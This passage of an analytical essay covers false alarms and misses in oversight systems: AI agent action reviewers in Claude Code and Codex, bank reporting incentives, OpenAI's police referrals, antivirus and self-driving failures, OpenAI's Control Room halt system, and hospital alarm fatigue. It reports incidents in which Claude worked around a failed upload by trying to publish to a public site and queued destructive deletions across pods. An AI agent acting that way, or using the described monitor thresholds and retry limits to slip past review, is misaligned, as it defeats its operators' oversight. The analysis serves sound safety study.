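| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The "before" rates differ from those in the live test because the checkers don't always decide the same way twice. Both errors fell sharply for Claude Code and Qwen Code, and probably for Codex too, which changing the threshold could not have achieved. However, the added sentences were always complete and correct because they came from the answer key, and real users will write worse ones.

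Showing the checkers the output of the agent's tools helped little unless the request also included the rule. Without the rule, misses stayed at about 60% across ten model settings. With it, the output reduced misses from 9% to 2%. Evidence that a file belongs to a colleague, for example, is useful only if the checker also has the rule that colleagues' files are off limits.

Some of Codex's remaining misses came from how it combines two separate ratings, one for how well the user has authorised an action and one for how risky the action is. In one run with the rules stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. Blocking every action with a low authorisation rating would have caught those 16, but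 it would presumably also have blocked some permitted actions whose authorisation Codex had rated too low.

Replacing the checker with a stronger model did not help either. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues tried Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one. But the new model refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action whenever its checker returns no verdict. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134. The rule about missing verdicts acted as a tripwire, similar to one in some industrial safety systems that shuts down the plant when a sensor reports its own fault. Ye counts those shutdowns as spurious trips.

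## Penalties for misses and over-reporting

People who raise an alarm often leave most of the investigation to others, as when a bank reports a customer or an AI company refers a user to the police. If the authorities punish them for failing to report real threats but never for mistaken reports, their safest course is to report even cases that are almost certainly harmless.

Suppose an analyst can escalate a case in five minutes, and an investigator then spends three hours on it. The analyst expects half of all missed threats to be discovered, and thinks that being blamed for one would be as bad as losing a year's work, or about 100,000 minutes. Escalating is in the analyst's interest whenever the chance of a threat is above 1 in 10,000. For cases at that threshold, investigators spend 30,000 hours for every threat they find. This could be worthwhile if the threat is terrible enough, but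 the analyst has no reason to consider whether it is.

### Takáts's model of bank reports

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2011) analysed this problem for money laundering, which means moving criminal money so that it looks legitimate. US banks file a suspicious activity report when a customer's transactions look wrong, and the authorities use these reports to choose whom to investigate. One false report named Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate. The authorities can fine a bank that failed to report laundering, but not one that reported an honest customer.

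The model follows a single transfer through five steps:

1. The transfer is laundering with probability p, the base rate.
2. The bank chooses whether to monitor it, at a cost m. If it does, it receives a private signal, high or low, which is correct with probability s. A bank that doesn't monitor can't report, because the form requires details.
3. The bank chooses whether to file a report, at a cost c. The report can't convey how strong the bank's suspicion is.
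4. The authority knows only whether the bank filed a report. It chooses i, the probability that it will investigate far enough to learn the truth. Its capacity has no fixed limit, but the cost rises with the square of i, so it can't afford to investigate everything thoroughly.
5. If the authority discovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

Let q be the probability that the transfer is laundering, given the bank's signal. A bank that has monitored the transfer reports it when:

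q × i × fine > c

Here i is the probability of investigation without a report. The rule resembles the earlier one for the cost-minimising threshold, except that c covers only the bank's paperwork, not the authority's time or the harm to an innocent customer.

### How a larger fine can catch fewer launderers

This example applies Takáts's method to invented figures. Of 100,000 transfers, 1,000 are laundering, and the bank's signal about each transfer is correct 90% of the time. Monitoring a transfer costs the bank $1 and filing a report costs $100. If the bank reports only transfers with high signals, it files 10,800 reports, 900 of them about real laundering. The example also assumes that, given the authority's costs, its best response is to investigate half of the reported transfers and 0.67% of the others.

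A transfer with a low signal has a 1 in 892 chance of being laundering, and the authority has about a 1 in 149 chance of investigating it. If the bank doesn't report such transfers, it can expect a fine for about one in every 133,000. When the fine is below about $13.3 million, the expected fine per transfer is less than the $100 cost of a report, so the bank doesn't report them. Above that amount, it reports every transfer.

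In this example, the fine must also be at least about $195,000 to make monitoring worthwhile for the bank. A bank that stops monitoring saves an average of $11.80 per transfer, but it can no longer report the 900 cases it would have recognised.

| | No fine | $195,000 to $13.3 million | Above $13.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 0 | 10,800 | 100,000 |
| Share of reports that are laundering | – | 8.3% | 1% |
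| Transfers investigated | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Laundering cases caught | 60 | 451 | 60 |

The authority investigates 6,000 transfers in every column. When the bank reports everything, reports no longer help the authority choose which transfers to investigate, so it catches no more than it would by picking at random. The public is also worse off than with no fine, because the bank has spent money on 100,000 useless reports. As fines increase, prosecutions rise and then fall. Takáts calls this an "information Laffer curve", after the curve that relates tax rates to revenue.

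The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. When the harm is greater, the authority investigates more transfers on its own, so a bank that doesn't report is more likely to be caught, and the existing fine may be large enough to make it report everything. A government that raises fines after an attack therefore adds to an incentive to report that the extra investigations have already strengthened.

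Reports switch so abruptly from useful to useless only because the signal has two values. With a graded suspicion score, a rising fine would gradually lower the bank's threshold for reporting. A more important assumption is that nobody can check afterwards what the bank knew when it stayed silent. If an inspector could check this, the authority could fine careless banks without also fining those that made a reasonable judgement and turned out to be wrong.

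### Evidence from the United States and Italy

In a working version of the article, Takáts (2006) compared the model with US data from 1996, when suspicious activity reports began, to 2004. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, imposed $0.1 million in fines for neglected reporting in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", in which banks filed reports regardless of their level of suspicion.

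This pattern fits the model but is weak evidence for it. The data cover one country for less than a decade, and Takáts had to assume that the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant. Prosecutors may also have turned to other crimes for reasons unrelated to the quality of bank reports.

*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) had better data and found no such decline. It used confidential records from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority to compare banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authority then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which more pressure improves reporting until the fine passes the upper limit. Italian banks may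 have been below that limit. A rise in reports after a crackdown therefore does not by itself show that banks are over-reporting.

### What investigators do with 4.8 million reports

US institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties that year.

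FinCEN presents several figures as evidence that investigators rely on the reports. For example, in 88.6% of the criminal cases that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened, the main subject appeared in at least one filing under the same law, which also covers routine reports of large cash transactions. Such a figure can't show that the reports are informative, because it would be 100% if banks reported every customer.

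The share of investigations that began with a report is a more useful measure. About 12% of the IRS's new criminal investigations originated in a filing, and nearly nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report. So American reports are not as worthless as those in the last column of the table. But about 20,000 suspicious activity reports, roughly 0.4% of a year's total, named subjects of the five FBI programmes for which FinCEN gives figures. Other agencies use the reports too, so the share that helps somebody is presumably higher.

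Nobody can say how much higher. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies largely don't record how they use the reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). FinCEN therefore can't tell banks which of their reports were useful. BuzzFeed News cited sources who said that most suspicious activity reports are never read. GAO did find that investigators had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the routine cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Banks have to file these whenever a cash transaction exceeds $10,000, so the low figure mainly reflects the fixed dollar threshold and can't be applied to reports based on suspicion.

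### Charging for reports

Takáts's first remedy is to lower an excessive fine. Supervisors could also promise a period without fines to banks that report well. Neither helps if no fine is both large enough to make a bank monitor transfers and small enough to keep it from reporting all of them. In the invented example, this happens once monitoring a transfer costs more than about eight times as much as filing a report.

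Automation could bring this about. If software cut the cost of a report from $100 to 10 cents while monitoring still cost $1 per transfer, the bank would monitor only if the fine were at least $16,700, but would report everything once the fine exceeded $13,300. Takáts expected technology to make reports cheaper and proposed charging a fee for each one. The fee gives the bank a reason to leave out its weakest cases and charges it for the investigators' time each report takes. The authority could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, so banks would be no poorer on average but would still pay for each additional report.

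If the fine for not reporting is too small, charging banks a fee for reports will make them report fewer of their real suspicions. The authority would need a fair idea of both error rates to set the fee, and American agencies don't collect the data.

The US government has moved towards the first remedy. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule under which regulators would concentrate on significant or systemic failures rather than minor technical ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). In the proposal, FinCEN accepts that banks can't detect and report everything (JD Supra, *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Washington had asked banks to measure success "by the volume of paperwork", in a statement quoted in Compliance Alliance's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution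 Programs*. The rule was still a proposal in late October, when Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or just weaker.

### Child-protection tips

US law creates a similar imbalance for online platforms. A platform that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and faces a fine if it knowingly fails to. A mistaken report made in good faith carries no fine. But the law doesn't require platforms to search for this material, so a platform can avoid the fine by not looking, whereas a bank in Takáts's model can be fined even for what it didn't know about. A very large fine could therefore lead platforms to monitor less as well as report more.

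OpenAI does look, and it sent the centre 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The centre reviews reports and passes them to the police. The total overstates the number of separate cases, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image and also counts supplementary reports.

OpenAI's totals don't show what share of these tips the police could use, or how that share changed as the volume grew, so they can't show whether the tips have become less informative. A high volume may simply reflect a large amount of abuse, and a picture is more often plainly illegal than a transfer is plainly money laundering. Even so, the police have to deal with every tip they receive, and mistakes can be very serious for the people reported, as the London teacher whom Instagram wrongly banned had reason to fear. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening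 the fight against online child sexual abuse*, the company released a new detection tool and support for investigators in November 2026. If other companies adopt the tool, the volume of tips will probably rise, and police forces will need the extra help.

### The Tumbler Ridge killings

OpenAI also refers some users to the police because they may be about to hurt somebody. This requires predicting what a person will do, whereas an illegal image is itself the offence.

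In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Canada. After a human reviewed the account, OpenAI banned it for breaking the company's rules on violence. OpenAI did not tell the police. Its vice president of global policy later wrote to the Canadian government that this was because the company saw no "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). On 10 February 2026, the same user killed her mother and stepbrother in the town of Tumbler Ridge, then five children and a teacher at a local school, and then herself. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

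The detector and the first stage of human review had both worked. The miss came at the final step, when OpenAI decided whether to refer the case. A more sensitive detector would have made no difference to that account, but it might have found a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police named the killer.

OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria before it wrote to the government on 26 February. O'Leary dated the change to "several months ago", and Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked for the exact date. The earlier rule allowed a referral when a reviewer judged someone an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. Under the newer criteria, the risk must still be imminent and credible, but the user need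 not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the June account. After the killings, the company also promised to keep revising the criteria and to review its automated systems' thresholds periodically.

There is a good case for the looser criteria. People who plan violence don't necessarily explain their whole plan to a chatbot, so a rule that requires a target, a weapon and a date will miss many of them. The police can also check things OpenAI can't, such as whether the person owns guns or has threatened anyone before. A referral is then like the first stage of a cascade, with the police as the more careful second stage. The possible loss from a miss is also enormous. A referral in June would have given the police almost eight months to act before the killings. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the killings could have been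 prevented, though no one can be sure of that.

The case against loosening is that harmless people could be hurt. OpenAI stressed its users' privacy in its letter, and its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that people discuss violence in fictional, historical and personal ways. An unexpected visit from armed officers could frighten or even endanger a novelist or an angry teenager. Some people in distress might also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have steered them towards help. A police visit is a far more intrusive second stage than a classifier that rereads a transcript, so a false alarm here does more harm than almost any other in AI oversight.

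Eby argued that AI companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds when there are "no apparent consequences" for failing to meet them, and called for a national minimum. In Takáts's terms, he thought the fine was too small to make OpenAI report properly. That may well have been true in 2025, when Canadian privacy law didn't require companies to tell the police about troubling behaviour. The pressure has grown since then. The family of an injured girl has sued OpenAI for negligence, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). These consequences all follow from a miss, and I know of no comparable penalty for reporting a harmless user to the police.

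One of Takáts's assumptions fits AI companies less well than banks, because an inspector can reread the conversation that OpenAI's reviewer saw if the company keeps it. A regulator could therefore judge whether each decision was reasonable on the evidence at the time and penalise only careless ones. It would also have to examine a sample of decisions that ended well, because a conversation looks much more ominous to someone who knows that its author went on to kill.

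### What the referrals have led to

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but did not say how many led to arrests or charges, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. It also has not published a count of referrals in which police found no danger. So we can't tell whether the looser criteria increased the number of referrals, or how many of any additional referrals were justified.

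OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and refers fewer than one in a million of them to the police per quarter. 200 cases spread over several countries are unlikely to overwhelm the police. However, the low volume doesn't indicate how precise the referrals are, because people who are about to commit murder are also extremely rare.

Two cases are public in some detail. In the first, a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local police learned from the woman that he had been harassing her by phone and text. He pleaded guilty in August to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述"杀害前女友"计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that his lawyer said he owned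 no guns. Whether or not he would have killed her, the alarm was correct because he was already harassing her, which police could confirm from her messages.

The Brazilian case is harder to judge. Rijo reports that authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. He denies guilt. His lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police also received only the user's side of the conversation. Without the replies, investigators may be unable to tell whether a user was answering a question, continuing a story or making a plan, and they then have less information than the reviewer who decided to contact the police.

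OpenAI plans to publish its first community safety report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and a new edition every six months. It has promised "relevant data" but has not said which figures it will include. Referral totals alone would show little about how well the looser criteria work. To assess that, the police would have to tell OpenAI what they found in each case, even if they found nothing, and OpenAI would have to publish the results for referrals that its old criteria would have ruled out.

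## Automatic blocks and shutdowns triggered by false alarms

Many oversight systems act as soon as an alarm goes off, whereas police officers who receive a referral from OpenAI can first find out that the user is harmless. This speed matters when a threat can do its damage in seconds. But nobody can dismiss a false alarm before the system responds, so each one causes the full disruption of the response, whether that means repeating a command or halting a training run.

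### Antivirus software that disabled healthy computers

On 21 April 2010, the security company McAfee sent out a routine antivirus update with a new rule for detecting W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that attacks core Windows files. On computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, the rule also matched healthy copies of svchost.exe, which Windows needs to run many basic services. The antivirus software automatically quarantined the file. The computers lost their network connections, and many restarted repeatedly.

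McAfee estimated that the update had seriously affected fewer than 0.5% of its business customers. This percentage is a poor guide to the number of computers affected, because a customer with 25,000 machines counts only once. The Associated Press reported that 8,000 of the 25,000 computers at the University of Michigan's medical school crashed, and that about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries.

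McAfee blamed its testing, which had not covered XP Service Pack 3 with the current version of its own software. Its staff had also skipped the usual peer review. If the software had needed an administrator's permission first, the administrator might well have noticed the problem after a few machines. Instead, the software repeated the same mistake on every vulnerable computer that installed the update. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but the damaged computers were offline and couldn't download a correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

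A false alarm can disable the means of correcting it. In September 2012, an update to Sophos's antivirus software caused it to mistake several programs' updaters, including its own, for malware. On computers set to delete suspicious files, the software could delete the updater it needed to download the fix. The much larger CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 resulted from a faulty update that crashed the security software, not from a false alarm.

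### Uber's one-second delay

Engineers can reduce the harm from false alarms by making the system wait before it acts. Uber did this with its self-driving test cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then delayed braking for one second.

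Uber called this delay "action suppression". The software sometimes detected hazards that weren't there, and braking hard or swerving for no reason is itself dangerous. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator in the driver's seat time to take over. But the software sounded no warning until the one-second delay had ended, and the operator had been looking at her phone. The warning came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving.

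When the software recognised the danger, the car was roughly 22 metres away and travelling at just over 40 mph, too fast to stop in time. Full braking from that point, at the 7 metres per second squared that Uber allowed, would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph, ignoring the time brakes need to build up force. Uber's software would not have braked that hard even without the delay, because it braked fully only when that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed the car gradually and alerted the operator.

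The delay was only part of the failure. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety management among the contributing factors. The software had also lost more than four seconds to poor classification before the delay began. Uber later removed the delay and improved the software. In Uber's simulation of the same approach, the revised version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Most of that improvement must have come from recognising the hazard sooner, because the delay had lasted only one second.

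### What a mistaken response costs

When a car brakes automatically because of a false alarm, the braking can't be undone. Developers of AI systems can often choose a response that is easier to reverse.

| Response | Example | Usual cost of a false alarm | How to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | Claude Code, Codex | One more attempt | The agent tries another way |
| Switch to a weaker model | Fable 5, Codex | A worse answer, sometimes a failed task | The user repeats the work with the stronger model, if it will accept the request |
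| Hand over to a person | Claude Code after repeated blocks | A wait of seconds, or a whole night if nobody is there | The person lets the agent continue |
| End the session | Claude Code with no user present | Unfinished work | Somebody restarts the task |
| Halt a training run | OpenAI's research jobs | Idle computers and delayed research | Staff clear the job to resume |

Switching to a weaker model may matter little for a general question, but it can be disruptive in the middle of a difficult task. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a developer's article about OpenAI's Codex, describes a cyber-risk classifier that sends some requests to an older model and hides other responses entirely. OpenAI offers verified security professionals a way to avoid these restrictions through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The article cites a user who complained that false alarms had also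 interfered with their verification for the programme, a problem similar to Sophos's software removing its own updater.

The consequences in the last row vary the most. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It examined each workload before letting it resume, and described the "great cost and delays" of meeting its new security standards. A significant number of workloads were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the front of the queue, so the halt had evidently interrupted that research too. The threat was real, and much of the delay came from rebuilding the research environments, which a false alarm would not require. But after a mistaken halt, staff would still have to establish that each job was safe before restarting it. A whole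 model can also go offline, as Fable 5 did in June when it was suspended over a miss that its developer considered minor.

### If every false alarm ended the session

Auto mode lets a blocked agent try another approach, as long as it doesn't just work around the block, and stops it only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic says this makes false positives "survivable", since a wrongly blocked agent usually has to retry only once.

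Auto mode's false-alarm rate is 0.4% per checked action. If each false alarm ended the session, an agent would get through an average of 250 harmless actions before a wrongful stop. Short tasks would mostly survive, but long ones would become impractical, because somebody would have to start again after each stop. For a task with n checked actions and a false-alarm rate f, the average number of actions needed to finish is:

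(1 / (1 − f)^n − 1) / f

This assumes that false alarms are independent and that each stop loses all the work so far.

| Checked actions in the task | Chance of finishing without a wrongful stop | Average actions needed if every stop means starting again | Average wrong blocks if each costs one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82% | 55 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 45% | 307 | 0.8 |
| 500 | 13% | 1,600 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 13,500 | 4 |

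A thousand-action task would take more than thirteen times the necessary work, whereas the actual rule would add about four attempts. In practice, a restarted agent could often continue from files it had saved, which would reduce the loss. But if the classifier consistently misjudged a command the task required, the agent would hit the same block every time and never finish.

About 10% of sessions at Gusto included a block, so a rule that ended every session with a block would have cut off all of them. Some of those blocks were presumably justified, and in those sessions ending the work might have been worth the harm.

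### Limits of trying again

If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.4% of actions, three in a row would occur in about one of every 80,000 sessions with 200 checked actions. But an agent that has just been wrongly blocked tends to try something similar next. If the classifier also blocked half of those further attempts, a quarter of initial false alarms would grow into three blocks in a row. About 18% of 200-action sessions would then reach the three-block limit, and those sessions would end if no user were present.

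The limit of twenty blocks causes a different problem in very long sessions. An agent that takes 5,000 checked actions can expect twenty false alarms, so it has about an even chance of reaching the limit without doing anything dangerous. Codex avoids this by counting only recent decisions. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's guide to the automatic reviewer in Codex, the software interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. If false alarms were independent and occurred at auto mode's rate, ten in 50 reviews would almost never happen, however long the agent worked. Dangerous attempts that were spread out could also stay below that limit, although the reviewer would still judge each one.

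Codex also lets the user approve one recently denied action for a single retry. The reviewer checks the action again with the user's approval in view and can still refuse. The approval doesn't authorise similar actions later, so it can correct only that one mistake. If the reviewer runs out of time, Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can work freely. The automated reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. The agent continued by a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

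The snapshot does not show how many of the seven denials were mistakes. In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1%. If those users were always right, the reviewer wrongly denied the other 0.9%. At that rate, it would wrongly deny six or seven of 720 requests, so all seven denials in the snapshot could have been false alarms. Some users may have approved requests they should have refused, so the number of false alarms could be lower.

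When an agent tries again, it has to find another way to finish its task, and the alternative may be more dangerous than the original action. A count of retries doesn't measure this risk. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode caught that attempt, but it will not catch every one. The obstacle in this case was an ordinary failure, but a mistaken block could prompt a similar workaround.

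### The Codex reviewer fault of July 2026

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of Codex with new instructions for its automatic reviewer. Four days later, version 0.144.2 restored the reviewer's previous policy, request format and tool behaviour. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* quotes the release note, in which OpenAI said it was "rolling back a prompting regression", meaning that a change to the reviewer's instructions had made it work worse.

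According to the article, the new instructions were meant to catch more dangerous operations but made the reviewer block ordinary work. It mistook sending code to a private repository for a data leak, publishing a software package for a supply-chain attack, and routine password changes for theft. The release note confirms the regression and the rollback but not these examples, and neither source gives a false-alarm rate. The article's account is plausible because the same command can send code to a private repository or leak it to a stranger.

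As at McAfee, a change meant to improve detection apparently reached users before anyone noticed that it blocked harmless things. The article is right that no set of tests can guarantee that new instructions for such a reviewer will be better in every respect, but a developer could still replay a large sample of ordinary actions before each release and compare how many the old and new instructions block.

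The damage from Codex's wrong blocks was easier to reverse than McAfee's. A wrongly blocked command leaves the user's files unchanged, and a new version of Codex could restore the old reviewer without technicians visiting users. Four days of wrong blocks could still ruin overnight jobs or lead users to switch the reviewer off.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI has built a system that can stop far larger jobs. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks models' work across the company's research computers, including training and evaluation, and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

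凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) reports that a monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, either alerts staff or pauses the job directly. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests more output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay and aims for an immediate stop.

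The 35 seconds begin only after a person or the monitor triggers the halt. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something suspicious, and staff then had another 30 minutes to clear it. If both steps took their full time, the halt would add only about 1% to that hour. Letting the monitor pause the job without waiting for staff therefore saves far more time than a faster shutdown mechanism could, but it also removes their chance to dismiss a false alarm before the job stops.

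Control Room stops a model from producing more output. A program the model has already started might keep running, so an operator may need separate controls to contain it. By contrast, auto mode checks a command before it runs, so the command does no harm while the classifier decides.

The system also stops jobs if Control Room fails or if somebody turns it off or tampers with it. Without this rule, every job would keep running after the halt system was disabled. But the rule can also cause a shutdown when there has been no suspicious activity. If Control Room were unavailable for 0.1% of the year, OpenAI's frontier research jobs would lose nearly nine hours of model output. All of them would stop together, so a single technical fault could interrupt more work than many mistaken alarms about individual jobs. The rule covers research, and OpenAI has separate emergency controls for its public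 services.

### When to stop before checking

An operator can compare an immediate stop with waiting for a person to check the alarm. Let q be the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm that a real threat would do during the check, and C the cost of stopping a harmless job until someone has cleared it. An immediate stop is better when:

qH > (1 − q)C

The rule resembles the earlier one for setting an alarm threshold, but H includes only the harm that happens while the person is checking. So a catastrophic threat can leave time for a check if it takes weeks to develop, while a much smaller threat may require an immediate stop if it can do all its damage in a minute.

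Suppose that pausing a training job for half an hour costs $10,000. If only one alarm in 100 is real, an immediate pause is worthwhile when a real threat would do more than $990,000 of damage in that half hour. If half of the alarms are real, the threshold falls to $10,000. Automatic pauses are therefore easier to justify when the detector is better at telling real threats from harmless activity, or when staff can quickly reverse a pause.

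A model that reaches the internet from a closed training environment is a strong candidate for an immediate stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, makes containment in sandboxed environments central to its safeguards during research. According to 日本時事新聞, training takes place without an internet connection, so harmless work should almost never trigger the automatic stop. This trigger is therefore likely to be much more precise than a general suspicion score. A faulty network sensor could still set it off, but the job could resume once staff had checked the connection. Without a stop, a model that had reached the internet could copy data or attack other computers, and nobody could reliably undo that.

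Blocking a single action can be justified on much weaker evidence. In another incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are small groups of running programs, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Those commands could have done their damage before a person finished reading an alert. If the user had wanted them, a block would have meant a question and a short wait.

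Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause damage. An agent that loses its session halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old system and others in the new one. A monitor that blocks the move before it starts avoids this problem, as does software that can restore the database to its earlier state. Without either safeguard, ending the session over a false alarm could do more damage than letting the job finish.

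The operator may also have a less disruptive response to use while somebody checks the alarm. Uber's car could have warned its safety driver and begun to slow gently as soon as the software detected a possible collision, even if the evidence didn't justify full braking. An operator could cut an AI agent's network access but let it continue working on local files. A false alarm would then delay a download or an upload, and a real attacker would lose the connection needed to send data out.

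## Alarm fatigue: evidence from hospitals and warning systems

An alarm sent to a person prevents harm only if the person acts on it. If false alarms make people respond more slowly or less often, a more sensitive detector could flag more threats while its users stop fewer of them. Most of the evidence on alarm fatigue comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors track heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit.

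### A month of alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would get about 187 audible alarms in a twelve-hour shift, roughly one every four minutes.

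The largest group, about 855,000 alarms, reported premature heartbeats. When hospitals began monitoring patients in the late 1960s, doctors thought these beats led to fatal heart rhythms, and nurses had standing orders to treat them with drugs. A trial published in 1989 found that patients given such drugs died more often than those given a placebo. Doctors have not treated patients for these beats since. The monitors were still reporting them 24 years later, although these San Francisco units had silenced the messages.

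Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 audible heart-rhythm alarms against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false. The false share varied widely by alarm type.

| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart pumping) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
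| Pause (no beat for three seconds) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (usually harmless) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient accounted for 45% of these alarms. The electrical signal from this patient's heart was weak in most of the monitor's channels, so the monitor kept missing beats that were plainly visible in another. But the false alarm rate was high even without this patient, because even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were too.

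Better settings could have prevented some of the alarms. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the hospital's standard limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Manufacturers also choose sensitive settings on purpose, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023), presumably because a missed emergency is much worse than a false alarm.

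### Why the published figures differ so much

*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found that the share of actionable alarms ranged from less than 1% to 36% across the studies it reviewed. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers define a false alarm, as it does in computer security. Some count an alarm as false only if it misreports the patient's condition, while others include every alarm that calls for no action.

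Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, judged both whether alarms were correct and whether they called for action. In a children's intensive care unit, 24% of alarms about a patient's condition were wrong, but 87% were non-actionable. On a general children's ward, the figures were 61% and 99%.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an action. Bonafide and colleagues included a bedside consultation with another clinician. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) counts only interventions against a physical deterioration. An alarm that only leads a nurse to examine the patient or reposition a sensor is therefore non-actionable, even if the nurse had good reason to look.

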